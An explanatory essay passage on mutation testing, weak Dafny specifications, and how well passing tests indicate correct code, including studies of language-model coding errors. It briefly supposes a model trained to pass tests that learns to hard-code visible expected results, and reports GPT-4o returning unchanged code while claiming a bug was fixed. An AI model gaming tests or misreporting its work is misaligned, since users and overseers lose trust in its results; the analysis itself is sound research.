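In four of the five cases, a useless method that returns either the tree unchanged or an empty list satisfies the specification. The last two rows show the same flaw with very different numbers of survivors, so the number of survivors is a poor guide to how serious a weakness is.

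### Deleting one block

Amaral and colleagues open their paper with the common-elements method, the one with two survivors. The way Dafny verifies loops helps explain why deleting a single block exposes the method's flaw. The programmer supplies invariants, statements that must be true before the loop starts and after each pass. Dafny uses these to prove the postconditions because it doesn't work out what a loop achieves on its own.

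One invariant in the original method is that every element in the list so far occurs in both arrays. Removing the block that appends elements leaves the list empty, which satisfies this invariant and both postconditions, so the mutant survives.

The repair requires changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first postcondition and adding an invariant that the list contains every shared element the loop has passed so far. Dafny needs this invariant to prove the stronger postcondition for the original code. The mutant violates the invariant as soon as the loop passes a shared element, so Dafny rejects the mutant.

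In the experiment, two surviving mutants revealed the flaw, and neither came from the operator that deletes statements. One inserted a "break" at the start of the loop, which also leaves the list empty, and the other replaced an expression with a fixed value. Different mutations can expose the same missing requirement, so a tool doesn't need to produce one particular mutant.

### Operators taken from bug fixes

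The specifications killed significantly fewer mutants from the new bug-fix operators than from the standard ones, and Amaral and colleagues conclude that Dafny needs operators of its own. But at least part of the difference may come from a single operator, which swaps two neighbouring statements. It produced almost a third of the new operators' surviving mutants, and swapping statements that don't depend on each other doesn't change what the program does. Without it, the new operators' kill rate is 72.8%, practically the same as for the standard ones. This calculation pools all the mutants, whereas Amaral and colleagues' significance test compared scores program by program, so it doesn't overturn their result. However, a low kill rate alone is not enough to show that an operator is good at finding weak specifications.

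A better test is how many of the surviving mutants revealed a real weakness. The new operators did well on this test, producing 18% of all mutants but 25 of the 77 (32%) that led to a weak specification. However, all five weak specifications could have been found without them, because the standard operator that replaces an expression with a fixed value produced at least one revealing mutant for each. The sample is also too small to show whether operators modelled on human bug fixes find weaknesses that cruder operators miss.

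### IronSpec and mutants of the specification

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, mutate the specification and leave the implementation alone. They start from a Dafny program that already verifies. Their tool changes one operator or name in the specification, for example by replacing ≤ with <, and then filters the results:

1. It discards any mutant that is equivalent to the original specification or weaker, because the implementation is certain to satisfy it. For a mutated precondition, this comparison runs the other way.
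2. It discards mutants that make the specification vacuous.
3. It runs the original proof against each remaining mutant and keeps those that pass.

A surviving mutant shows that the implementation does something the original specification doesn't require. The developer then decides whether it should. This puts IronSpec on the vacuity side of the duality.

Goldweber and colleagues give two reasons for mutating the specification rather than the code. Specifications are usually shorter, so they have fewer mutants. A tool can also often prove that one specification is weaker than another, whereas comparing two pieces of code is much harder. They expected mutating the code to produce many more false alarms for people to sort through, and the 157 equivalent mutants in MutDafny's sample support this. But IronSpec produces false alarms too, because a good specification often leaves open choices that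 the implementation has to make.

Amaral and colleagues tested 14 specifications, including those of six real verified systems, and found ten bugs in those six. By their count, mutation accounted for two specification faults. Another five came from a much simpler check of whether the postconditions mention the method's inputs and constrain all of its outputs. Two of these five were in Amazon's data encryption library. Its encryption method could have returned a single zero byte for every input, and the proof would still have passed.

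IronSpec's mutation step could miss the flaw in the common-elements method. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first postcondition produces a strictly stronger specification that the code satisfies, which is the kind of mutant the tool is designed to find. But the original proof lacks the invariant needed for the stronger postcondition, so the proof would fail and the tool would discard the mutant that repairs the specification.

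### High scores with a guarantee missing

Goldweber and colleagues illustrate weak specifications with a sorting method whose only postcondition is that the output is in ascending order. The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input, so a method that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Suppose the implementation sorts by repeatedly swapping two elements. A mutant that changes a comparison or a loop bound still only swaps elements, so it can put them in the wrong order but cannot lose any. If the output is out of order, the postcondition rejects the mutant. The score can therefore be perfect even though half of the specification is missing, as with the method for the larger of two numbers. The check for unused inputs finds the problem because the postcondition doesn't mention the input.

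Even when some mutants violate the missing requirement, the score may barely change. If 96 of 100 inequivalent mutants build an invalid search tree and the other four build a valid one but fail to insert the value, a specification that requires only a valid tree scores 96%. The score counts all mutants equally, although the four survivors show that the specification allows an insertion method that doesn't insert the value. Amaral and colleagues say that a single survivor may be enough to reveal a weakness. The list of survivors is more useful than the percentage for finding missing requirements.

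### Survivors and kills that mislead

If 55% of all survivors were equivalent, as in the sample of 24 files, removing them would raise the pooled score from 71.5% to about 85%. The true figure could be quite different, because the sample covered only methods with postconditions and 50 of the survivors examined, more than a sixth, remained undecided.

Dafny can also reject a mutant that behaves correctly, because it rejects any mutant it fails to prove correct, whereas a test kills a mutant only when an input gives a wrong result. In *DSpec2Test*, Pinto, Faria and colleagues (2026) generated tests for 170 MutDafny mutants that had failed verification. They inspected the mutants that no test killed and found that 17 behaved exactly like the original and another 22 did not compile. At least a tenth of the 170 apparent kills therefore involved no change in behaviour.

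This can happen when a mutation disturbs the proof but not the result. For example, an invariant may mention a counter that has no effect on the output. A mutant that starts the counter at a different value returns the same results but violates the invariant. The solver can also fail for reasons unrelated to the mutation. Tomb and Joshi verified two code bases five times each while varying the solver's random seed and the names and order of its inputs, none of which affects the program's meaning. Ordinary verification failed 18 times on one code base and 13 times on the other. These failures are few for code bases with thousands of proof goals, but any such failure on a mutant would count as a kill.

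Invariants can also inflate the score. Suppose a programmer adds the new invariant to the common-elements method but leaves the "if" in the postcondition. Dafny now rejects the mutant without the append block because it violates the invariant, and the score rises. But the specification that callers rely on is as weak as before. Someone could replace the whole body with one that returns an empty list. The invariant would disappear along with the loop, and the new method would verify.

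## From a mutation score to confidence in a program

A mutation score describes how a check responds to small changes in one program, but people often read it as evidence about the program itself. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) takes a strong version of this view in its study of fuzzers, tools that run programs on many generated inputs. It calls the number of surviving mutants a "true ordinal measure" of the defects left in a program, meaning that more survivors indicate more defects. It argues that one-token faults match mutants directly and that the coupling effect covers larger faults. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) adds that developers later find fewer bugs where the score was higher.

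The step from the score to the program's correctness needs four premises:

1. If the program is wrong, a correct program is close to it.
2. Tests that kill the mutants also detect the errors that the program's producer makes.
3. The mutation score therefore estimates the detection rate d, the share of the producer's wrong programs that the check rejects.
4. Nobody chose the program because it passed this check.

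*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) defines the detection rate for a single wrong program as the probability that the tests find at least one error in it. Here d is the average detection rate over all wrong programs from one source.

### How often a passing program is wrong

Even a high detection rate does not settle whether a program that passed is correct. Suppose a source of programs, which may be a person, a search algorithm or a language model, produces a correct program with probability c. The check accepts every correct program and rejects a share d of the wrong ones. A program is then both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − c)(1 − d), and the check accepts a program of either kind with probability c + (1 − c)(1 − d). Therefore:

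wrong share of passing programs = (1 − c)(1 − d) / [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

The table applies the formula to 1,000 programs from each of two sources.

| Source | c | d | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | Wrong share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.95 | 700 | 15 | 2.1% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 44% |

The same tests can give both sources the same mutation score, because the score depends only on the tests and the text of the program. Source B is worse than A in both c and d. If only A's c fell, to 0.2, and its d stayed at 0.95, the wrong share would be 17%. If only its d fell, to 0.8, the wrong share would be 8%.

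*Odds Law* (2026) gives an equivalent formula using odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a program is correct by a fixed ratio, the probability of accepting a correct program divided by the probability of accepting a wrong one. For source A this ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, so odds of 7 to 3 become 140 to 3. For source B the ratio is 5, and odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 4.

The rule requires the check's mistakes to be independent of the producer's, once we know whether the program is correct. A programmer who thinks every fourth year is a leap year and also writes the expected results violates this condition. So does anyone who runs the same tests twice and counts the second pass as new evidence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows for such dependence by modelling how repeated calls to a verifier correlate.

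Some earlier researchers left c out. They reasoned that a program that passed the tests is probably free of faults, because a faulty one would very probably have failed, and they used the strength of the tests as a level of confidence. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, object that two programs can have the same level of confidence even though it is rational to trust one much more than the other. They treat development as drawing one program from a hypothetical population of programs that could have been written, and c is the fraction of that population that is correct.

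For a human project, the population is hypothetical because nobody writes the same program a thousand times. A language model can write the same program many times, so we can measure c if a correct reference program exists.

Bertolino and Strigini also point out that faults that tests find easily tend to cause frequent failures in use. If a program is so complex that it almost certainly contains some fault, making its faults easier to find can leave it less trustworthy, even after it has passed its tests. The formula above doesn't capture this because it counts a program that fails once a century as wrong, just like one that fails every day.

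### Errors far from the delivered program

The evidence that faults are small comes mostly from repairs that people made to their own code. A person or model that misunderstands a task can write a program that no small repair will fix. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which such misunderstanding was the most common problem in wrong programs written by a model.

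One can reply that closeness matters only for the proof by elimination. An estimate of d only needs the tests to detect the producer's errors, and a program that solves the wrong problem will usually fail many tests. This reply is reasonable, but it depends entirely on coupling.

### A table of squares

Researchers have mostly measured coupling using mutants of correct code. Just and colleagues, for instance, mutated the fixed version of each program. A developer has only the delivered program to mutate, and that program may be wrong.

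Suppose the task is to return the square of a positive whole number x, and the tests use the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Someone delivers this program:

```
if x = 1, return 1
else if x = 2, return 4
else if x = 3, return 9
else if x = 4, return 16
else return 25
```

It passes all five tests but returns 25 for the input 6 and is wrong for every larger number too. Changing any of the five returned constants makes a test fail, so the score for these mutants is 100%. The table shows what happens when a mutation replaces one of the four equals signs, where k is the number in the altered comparison.

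| Replacement for "=" | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ≠, < or > | input k falls through to the last line and gives 25 | killed |
| ≥ | input k + 1 gives the square of k | killed |
| ≤ | none, because earlier lines have dealt with all smaller inputs | survives, equivalent |

The tests kill 16 of these 20 mutants, and the other four are equivalent. Including the five constants, the score is 21 out of 21. If the task also allowed zero and negative numbers, the four mutants with ≤ would no longer be equivalent but would still survive, and the score would drop to 84%. Those survivors would lead a developer to test zero or −1, but not 6.

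A correct solution is "return x × x". Replacing the multiplication sign with a plus, a minus or a division sign produces three mutants, and the same five tests kill all of them. The tests therefore get the same perfect mutation score on the correct program as on the table of squares.

The table is also closer to a correct program than it looks. Replacing the last constant, 25, with "x × x" changes one token and adds two, and makes the program correct for every input. If Φ extends to three tokens, the competent programmer hypothesis therefore holds here, and coupling fails instead. The repaired program agrees with the delivered one on all five tests, so it would survive as a mutant, and a developer who looked at it would see the problem at once. But ordinary mutation operators would not generate this mutant, because they replace a constant only with another constant.

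Small differences in coding style can determine whether the score reveals untested inputs. Suppose the program had a separate line for x = 5 and returned 0 for everything else. The mutant that changes that 0 and the mutant that changes "x = 5" to "x ≥ 5" would both survive, because no test uses a number above 5. The score would be 24 out of 26, and both survivors would point to the untested inputs. A producer that wanted a high score would therefore have a reason to write the first version instead.

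Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) note in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* that mutation testing also presupposes tests that pass on the delivered code. A test that exposes a bug in that code fails, so the analysis leaves out the tests that matter most. They conclude that mutation scores are meaningless for judging whether tests can find a bug already present in the code.

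### The "beat the system" experiment

Budd and colleagues tried to find out how badly mutation testing could fail. Their system applied 23 mutation operators to FORTRAN programs. In each trial, an expert in programming and mutation testing received a program and a full description of its errors, then looked for tests that the faulty program passed but the mutants failed. Budd and colleagues reasoned that if even this expert could not hide an error, the system would reveal it to any user.

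They used 11 programs from earlier studies of testing, with 25 errors in total. The expert managed to hide only five.

| Type of error | Errors | Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing path | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong condition | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong calculation | 12 | 11 |
| Missing calculation | 3 | 2 |
| Missing clause in a condition | 1 | 0 |

By their count, branch analysis, which requires tests to follow every branch of the program, would have caught only eight of the 25.

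Mutants can lead a tester to inputs that reveal an error, as in a program that miscalculated a standard deviation. The program should have divided a quantity X by n − 1, where n is the number of observations, and taken the square root. Because of missing parentheses, it divided X by n and then subtracted 1. One mutation operator requires a test on which the calculated result is zero. The tester can try to meet this requirement in two ways, and both reveal the error. If the tester makes X zero, the right answer is 0, but the program returns 1 because it ignores the minus sign before taking the root. If the tester makes the faulty expression zero, X equals n and the program returns 0, but the right answer is greater than 1.

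Geller's leap-year program is among the successes, but no test exposed its error in this way. Budd and colleagues credit the discovery to a mutant that replaces "Y % 100 = 0", one half of a condition, with "true". This mutant is equivalent to Geller's version because that half never affects the result. The tester discovers the error only by trying to kill the mutant and asking why no test can. A tool that automatically removed equivalent mutants would also remove this clue.

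The five failures were partly due to the choice of operators. One program, translated from ALGOL, mishandled blank characters, and Budd and colleagues suggested a new operator that would force a test with a blank. Another error, in a program that C. A. R. Hoare had published, escaped in this experiment even though mutation testing had easily found it during ordinary debugging. But after early experiments, Budd and colleagues had already added an operator for a common misunderstanding of FORTRAN loops, and two of the 25 errors were of that kind. The operators were therefore partly fitted to the errors they were meant to find.

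The experiment is strong evidence for coupling in one respect, since tests chosen to hide an error are a much harder case than tests chosen to find it. But it is a worst case only over tests, because the errors were fixed before the expert chose them. Someone free to choose the program can easily reach a perfect score by writing a table of the expected results.

### From the score to the detection rate

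If coupling holds, killing mutants helps to detect errors, but the mutation score still need not be close to d. The score is the share of one tool's mutants that the test suite kills, whereas d is the share of wrong programs from a particular source that the suite detects. A test suite has a different d for each source.

The score also takes no account of the specification, which Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili give as a further reason to doubt the estimate in *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*. They took a 170-line method from a Java library, drew 20 random test suites from its 107 tests, and ranked the suites in two ways. The first ranking placed one suite above another if it killed all the mutants the other killed and more. The second did the same for the failures each suite revealed. On average, the two rankings agreed on only 18.6% of the pairs that at least one of them ordered.

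This figure is less damaging than it looks, because Ayad and colleagues created failures by changing every fifth, seventh or eleventh expected result. The failures were therefore unrelated to the structure of the code and could not have been predicted from any mutant. Rankings based on failures under different specifications agreed even less, on about 15% of pairs. The experiment does show that the same suite can be the best for one specification and mediocre for another, a difference that a score computed without the specification cannot reflect.

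A more modest use of the score is to compare checks without estimating d. Papadakis and colleagues found only weak correlations between mutation scores and fault detection among suites of equal size. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) argues that this finding casts doubt on comparing, say, a suite of 4 tests with one of 81. The finding doesn't affect an experiment that runs the same tests on the same mutants and changes only how the tests obtain their expected results.

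Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic about tests written by language models. They had 11 models write about 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the correct version of the code, mutation scores were useful for comparing different models' tests, even among suites of the same size. This supports using the score to choose a suite that will catch future mistakes in code that is correct now, but a score of 95% doesn't mean a detection rate of 95%. Estimating d requires collecting wrong programs from the source in question and counting how many the check rejects.

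### Choosing a program because it passed

Now suppose that a task is too hard for a source, so that none of the programs it can produce is correct, and that each attempt has a probability of 0.001 of passing anyway. The detection rate is 99.9%, which would be excellent for any real test suite. The probability that at least one of n independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that at least one program passes is 0.1% for a single attempt, 63% for 1,000 attempts, and 99.3% for 5,000. Every program that passes is wrong, and someone who sees only the program and its test results cannot tell that there were 4,999 other attempts.

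These figures depend on how the 0.001 is distributed over tasks. If a wrong program has the same 0.001 chance of passing on every task, 5,000 attempts will produce a false pass on nearly every task. If instead wrong programs always pass on one task in a thousand and never on the others, the share of tasks with a false pass stays at 0.1% however many attempts the source makes.

It is tempting to conclude that selection makes passing programs less reliable, but on a given task it doesn't. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, and w the probability that it is wrong but passes. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p − w. If the source stops at its first pass, that pass comes at attempt k with these probabilities:

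- with a correct program: (1 − p − w)ᵏ⁻¹ × p;
- with a wrong program: (1 − p − w)ᵏ⁻¹ × w.

The ratio of wrong to correct passes is w to p for every k, so a program that passed on the thousandth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passed on the first. More attempts on the same task turn more failures into passes, but the share of passes that are wrong stays the same. In the example with 5,000 attempts, that share is 100% from the beginning because p is zero.

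*Skeleton Coding* (2026) uses the same fact to prove a limit on tests. If no test can distinguish certain programs from a reference program, passing tests leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If only a tenth of those programs, by probability, are acceptable, and tests cannot detect what makes them acceptable, no finite test suite can raise the probability of an acceptable program above 10%.

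This also answers the objection that the fourth premise is false for nearly all software because programmers correct their code until it passes, and so select every delivered program partly for passing. The formula for the wrong share already takes the pass into account, and it remains valid as long as c and d describe the source that actually produced the program. Selection does harm when c is low, when the producer and the check share errors, or when training on passing programs changes how the source behaves on other tasks.

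### Resampling with an imperfect check

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) address the case of low c in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, where they study the practice of drawing programs from a language model until one passes. They note that the accuracy of this method cannot exceed the probability that a passing program is correct. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above that limit for a weaker model, the weaker model cannot match it by resampling, even with unlimited computing power.

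They also found that the share of false passes rises with the number of attempts. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the tasks that still need a tenth attempt are mostly hard ones, for which p is low. For any single task the ratio is still constant, since each attempt is independent of the ones before.

Their model divides tasks into easy and hard, and takes its values from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the HumanEval tasks. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The language model solves an easy task with probability 0.87 per attempt and a hard one with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. Of the programs that pass, 3.6% are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones, regardless of the number of attempts. Across all tasks, the share of passing programs that are wrong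 changes with the number of attempts as follows.

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still unsolved | Wrong share of programs that pass at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 62% |

After one attempt, the user has a correct program for 56% of the tasks, a wrong one for 11%, and none for the remaining third. With unlimited attempts, the correct share rises to 72% and the wrong share to 28%. Resampling therefore adds slightly more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts.

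In the model, the tests are equally good for every task. Stroebl and colleagues found that most of the difference between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests, so in practice d varies as well as c.

They contrast unit tests with proof checkers, which they call oracle verifiers because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. This is right for a mathematical theorem with an agreed statement. But resampling against a weak specification, such as the original one for the common-elements method, has the same kind of ceiling as resampling against weak tests.

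Nobody can observe c without knowing which programs are correct, but anyone can count how often a source passes. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use the same formula for the wrong share to study how it depends on this pass rate. If ρ is the pass rate, eliminating c gives:

wrong share of passing programs = (1 − ρ)(1 − d) / (ρd)

When a specification rejects 95% of wrong programs (d = 0.95) and half of a source's programs pass, 5% of the passing programs are wrong. If one program in eight passes, the wrong share rises to 37%. If one in 20 passes, it reaches 100%, because wrong programs alone would pass that often, so the passes are no evidence that the source ever gets the task right.

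Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on mathematical problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, and asked human experts to judge a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of them where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. This rise is much smaller than the formula implies for a fixed d, which would be a sevenfold increase from two attempts to eight. The verifier was also unreliable on the easiest problems, where more than a quarter of the accepted solutions were wrong.

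### Shared errors and changing sources

Independent attempts may still contain the same mistake. Valentin and colleagues drew ten programs per task from each of 16 language models and compared the programs' results on about 1,000 generated inputs. If two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreement reveals an error without a reference solution. Disagreements revealed errors on about two thirds of the tasks where a model had made any. On the other third, the comparison found no disagreement, which suggests that the ten programs had largely made the same mistake.

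If the same model also writes the tests and repeats the mistake in the expected results, d is zero for this error. A mutation tool cannot detect the problem, because its mutants differ from the delivered program and tests that repeat the program's mistake can still kill them.

The constant ratio also depends on a check that only accepts or rejects. Many systems instead score each candidate and keep the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this selection as a competition between the best-scoring correct answers and the best-scoring wrong ones. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough, the highest score in a large sample will probably belong to a wrong answer, even if correct answers score better on average. In that case, more attempts do make the selected answer worse on a single task.

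Training has a more lasting effect because it changes the model that writes the programs. Suppose a model writes a correct program half of the time, and the check rejects 95% of its wrong ones (d = 0.95). About 4.8% of the programs that pass are wrong. Training then rewards the model for passing, and it learns to return the expected results of any tests it can see. If half of its wrong programs now use this trick and always pass, d falls to about 0.48, and 34% of the programs that pass are wrong. The trick works on any task with visible tests, so it may be more widely useful to the model than the correct solution to a single task. The tests have not changed, so their mutation score on any program the model would have written before training is also unchanged.

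## Do language models make the errors that people make?

Suppose a language model writes a program from a task description, and nobody has trained the model on the check or discarded attempts that failed it. The program has then not been selected for passing the check, so the only difference from the traditional setting is who wrote the code. Nearly all the evidence for mutation testing comes from human faults. That evidence applies to the model's programs if tests that kill mutants also detect the model's errors, which is more likely if those errors are small. The variety of errors also matters, because a gap in the check does more harm when many programs contain the same error and pass.

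Language models learn to program from code that people wrote, bugs included, so they should make some of the same errors. But a model can also write fluent code for the wrong task, and such code may be far from any correct program. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites evidence for both. Fan and colleagues found that programs by Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, share common mistakes with human code, while Tambon and colleagues described ten bug patterns that differ from human ones.

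Models sometimes reproduce a human bug almost exactly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on completing lines of code that are prone to bugs. On conditional logic, GPT-3.5 produced 33 completions that matched or nearly matched the correct line, and 23 that matched or nearly matched the known bug. This setting favours human-like errors, though, because the model only continues existing code and doesn't have to work out its own solution.

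### What goes wrong in model-written code

In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,268 Python and Java tasks to GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder, and studied the programs that compiled but failed a test. They sorted the mistakes into seven categories and judged how far each program differed from the task. A "flawed" program takes the right approach but contains an error, a "partial" one gets a required part wrong or leaves it out, and a "divergent" one does something substantially different from the task.

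| Category | Share of mistakes | Flawed | Partial | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing condition | 30% | 46% | 50% | 5% |
| Wrong functionality | 21% | 8% | 45% | 47% |
| Misused library call or data structure | 15% | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| Wrong mathematics | 14% | 8% | 21% | 71% |
| Wrong, missing or badly formatted result | 11% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Wrong index | 5% | 49% | 37% | 14% |
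| Wrong text pattern or bit mask | 3% | 15% | 80% | 5% |

Weighting the categories by their shares gives roughly 37% flawed, 40% partial and 23% divergent. People also make the errors in the largest category, which are wrong or missing conditions. But nearly a quarter of the mistakes are in programs that took an entirely different direction.

Models make other kinds of error when they change an existing project. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, had GPT-4o, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder redo 212 small changes to eight C projects, most of them bug fixes. They could run the project's tests on 98 to 143 of each model's changes, and 72% to 87% of those passed. The failures were mainly incomplete fixes, empty patches, fixes to the wrong thing and deletions of unrelated code. People also leave bugs unfixed, but they seldom submit an empty patch as a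 fix. In one case GPT-4o returned the code unchanged with a message saying that the bug had been fixed.

Models also use functions and fields that don't exist. One change added a function that should return the number of entries in a JSON object, or 0 if its argument is not an object. GPT-4o and Ministral3 both called a function named "hashtable_size", which the project didn't contain. Qwen3-Coder read a field named "entries", although the real field was named "size". None of the three versions compiled. The human version compiled but returned −1 where the description specified 0, while all three models used the correct value. Qwen3-Coder's mistake is one token from correct code, but it has no bearing on the strength of a test suite because the compiler rejects the program before any tests run.

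### How far the errors are from correct code

The clearest evidence for distant errors comes from an old model. Valentin and colleagues cite some of Fan and colleagues' 2023 figures on the model's wrong programs for easy and medium LeetCode tasks. Of these programs, 57% did not properly implement the task and another 19% needed changes in several places, so at most a quarter could have been repaired in one place. That is not obviously worse than human code, since Gopinath and colleagues found that only about a quarter of bug fixes in C were confined to one place. The human figure may be too low, though, because a commit may also contain edits that the repair didn't need.

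Chen and colleagues came closest to directly measuring how far wrong programs are from correct ones. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides what two programs have in common by everything that occurs in either. The wrong programs had little in common with the reference solutions, scoring 0.22 to 0.44. Chen and colleagues then used a tool to repair each wrong program by repeatedly showing a model the failed tests. The wrong programs were much closer to their repaired versions, scoring 0.72 to 0.88.

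The second comparison is the relevant one for the competent programmer hypothesis, which requires only that some correct program is close, not that the reference solution is. It suggests that even programs with an unusual design often have a correct version nearby. But Jaccard similarity doesn't count edits. The tasks also had only three or seven tests on average, so some of the "repaired" programs may still be wrong.

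Code that reflects a serious misunderstanding can also be a small edit away from correct code. Chen and colleagues' example of wrong mathematics is a standard deviation that divides by the number of values, n, when the task required n − 1, so inserting "− 1" fixes it.

Another of their tasks was to check whether two words have the same characters. The intended solution ignores repeated letters, but the model's program compared how often each letter occurs in each word. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the phrase "same characters", and they trace more than half of the mistakes to misleading wording. A person could easily misread the task the same way.

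The program loops through each word and adds 1 to a letter's count whenever the letter recurs. If both loops set the count to 1 instead, the program ignores repeats and is correct. This changes one token in each loop, so the program written from the misreading is only two tokens from a correct one, and the hypothesis holds if Φ extends that far.

Coupling is another matter. A short correct solution turns each word into a set of letters and tests whether the two sets are equal. Nine simple mutants of it replace the equality with one of five other comparisons, use the same word twice, or leave out one of the two conversions to a set. Here are four possible tests:

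| Words | Correct result | Result of the model's program |
|---|---|---|
| abc, cab | true | true |
| ab, abc | false | false |
| abc, ab | false | false |
| aab, ab | true | false |

The first three tests kill all nine mutants, but the model's program passes all three. Only the fourth test exposes the misreading.

Mutating the model's own program gives a better result. In the first three tests no word contains a repeated letter, so the lines that add 1 never run, and every mutant of those lines survives. To kill one, a developer has to write a test with a repeated letter and decide what the answer should be. That test exposes the error unless its expected answer is based on the same misreading.

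### The missing comparison

There appears to be no study that compares naturally occurring human and model faults by their edit distance to the nearest correct program, or that measures how often model faults are coupled to standard mutants. Several come close:

- *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between the syntax trees of model-written errors and the nearest of 74,080 wrong programs by students. But the researchers had asked the models to make mistakes, so the results don't describe the mistakes that models make when they are trying to be right.
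- *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) compares repairs by three models of the GPT-5 family with the repairs that people made to their own competition programs. The models changed more lines than necessary and sometimes wrote an entirely new solution. The size of a model's repair is therefore only an upper limit on how far the program was from correct code.
- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had much of the material for a coupling study. They collected wrong programs from 12 models on 224 problems, with test suites that scored 86% on mutants of human solutions. But they used the mutants only to improve the tests, and did not ask whether killing more mutants meant catching more of the models' errors.

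The most controlled comparison is BugSourceBench, which Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) built for *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. It keeps the tasks and tests the same and varies only the source of the bug. Some bugs are failed attempts by the models Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. People made others by planting bugs in correct programs or editing a model's failed attempt. The types of error differed systematically between sources, and bugs from the same source clustered together.

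Choi and colleagues also trained a small model to repair the bugs. Their reported gains imply that, with the best training method, it repaired about half of the bugs that people had planted or edited, but little more than a fifth of those in unedited model-written programs. This fits the view that model errors are further from correct code. But the human bugs were small by design, because the annotators were told to plant them with one to four small edits.

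### Tests built from one producer's errors

A test suite designed around one producer's errors may miss another's. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* examines this with 1,840 recent problems from three programming-competition sites, with an average of 37 incorrect human submissions per problem. Test suites built mainly from model output missed human errors much more often than model errors. When the researchers mapped the errors by pattern, the models' errors formed a tight cluster, while people's errors were widely scattered.

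Part of that contrast may come from how many different sources the programs had. The main experiments used three open models, each set to give its most likely output, while the human programs came from many entrants in public contests. The contrast is still a reason not to have a model write both the programs and the tests. The models' programs easily passed tests that the models had written, but did substantially worse on a contest site's official tests.

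The researchers measured the detection rate and the share of problems for which a suite rejects every known wrong program. The table gives both for 270 of the problems, with 50 tests per problem. Each of these problems had about 41 incorrect programs written by people.

| How the tests were made | Detection rate | Problems with every wrong program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes inputs and expected results | 68% | 12% |
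| A tool varies existing inputs | 71% | 15% |
| Random inputs, with results from a correct program | 81% | 17% |
| A model writes inputs after studying human solutions, right and wrong | 91% | 33% |

If the best suites had caught each of a problem's 41 wrong programs independently with probability 0.91, they would have rejected all 41 on only about 2% of the problems. They actually did so on a third, so the missed errors are concentrated on certain problems, where the detection rate is well below average.

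Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't close the gap, because they tend to detect the same errors. Let p be the average probability that one test exposes an error, and ρ the average correlation between the tests' detections. According to an approximate model in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, the detection rate then approaches

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

as the number of tests grows. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 89%, so an unlimited number of such tests is worth no more than ten independent ones.

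A suite could also reject every error that people are known to make and still miss one that only models make. The 91% detection rate is for programs written by people and comes from a method based on human errors, so it may not hold for programs that models write. The mutation operators that Amaral and colleagues derived from bug fixes in Dafny projects have the same limitation, since they imitate the mistakes of the people who worked on those projects.

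So far, however, tests informed by human errors seem to catch more model errors. On 101 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, replacing its tests with the human-informed ones lowered the models' average pass rate by about a tenth. In another experiment, the researchers took model programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Human errors may be so scattered that tests for them also cover most of the region where model errors cluster. Or the human-informed tests and LeetCode's may be more thorough than LiveCodeBench's. Neither experiment can reveal model errors that both sets of tests miss.

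### Errors that several models share

Engineers have long hoped to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether programs by language models do. They first removed the programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest in pairs. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

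FᵢFⱼ / T.

If two programs fail three and four of ten tests, they should share 1.2 failures on average by chance. In an average problem, 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Some of the excess may arise because this calculation treats all tests as equally difficult, while certain tests are hard for every program.

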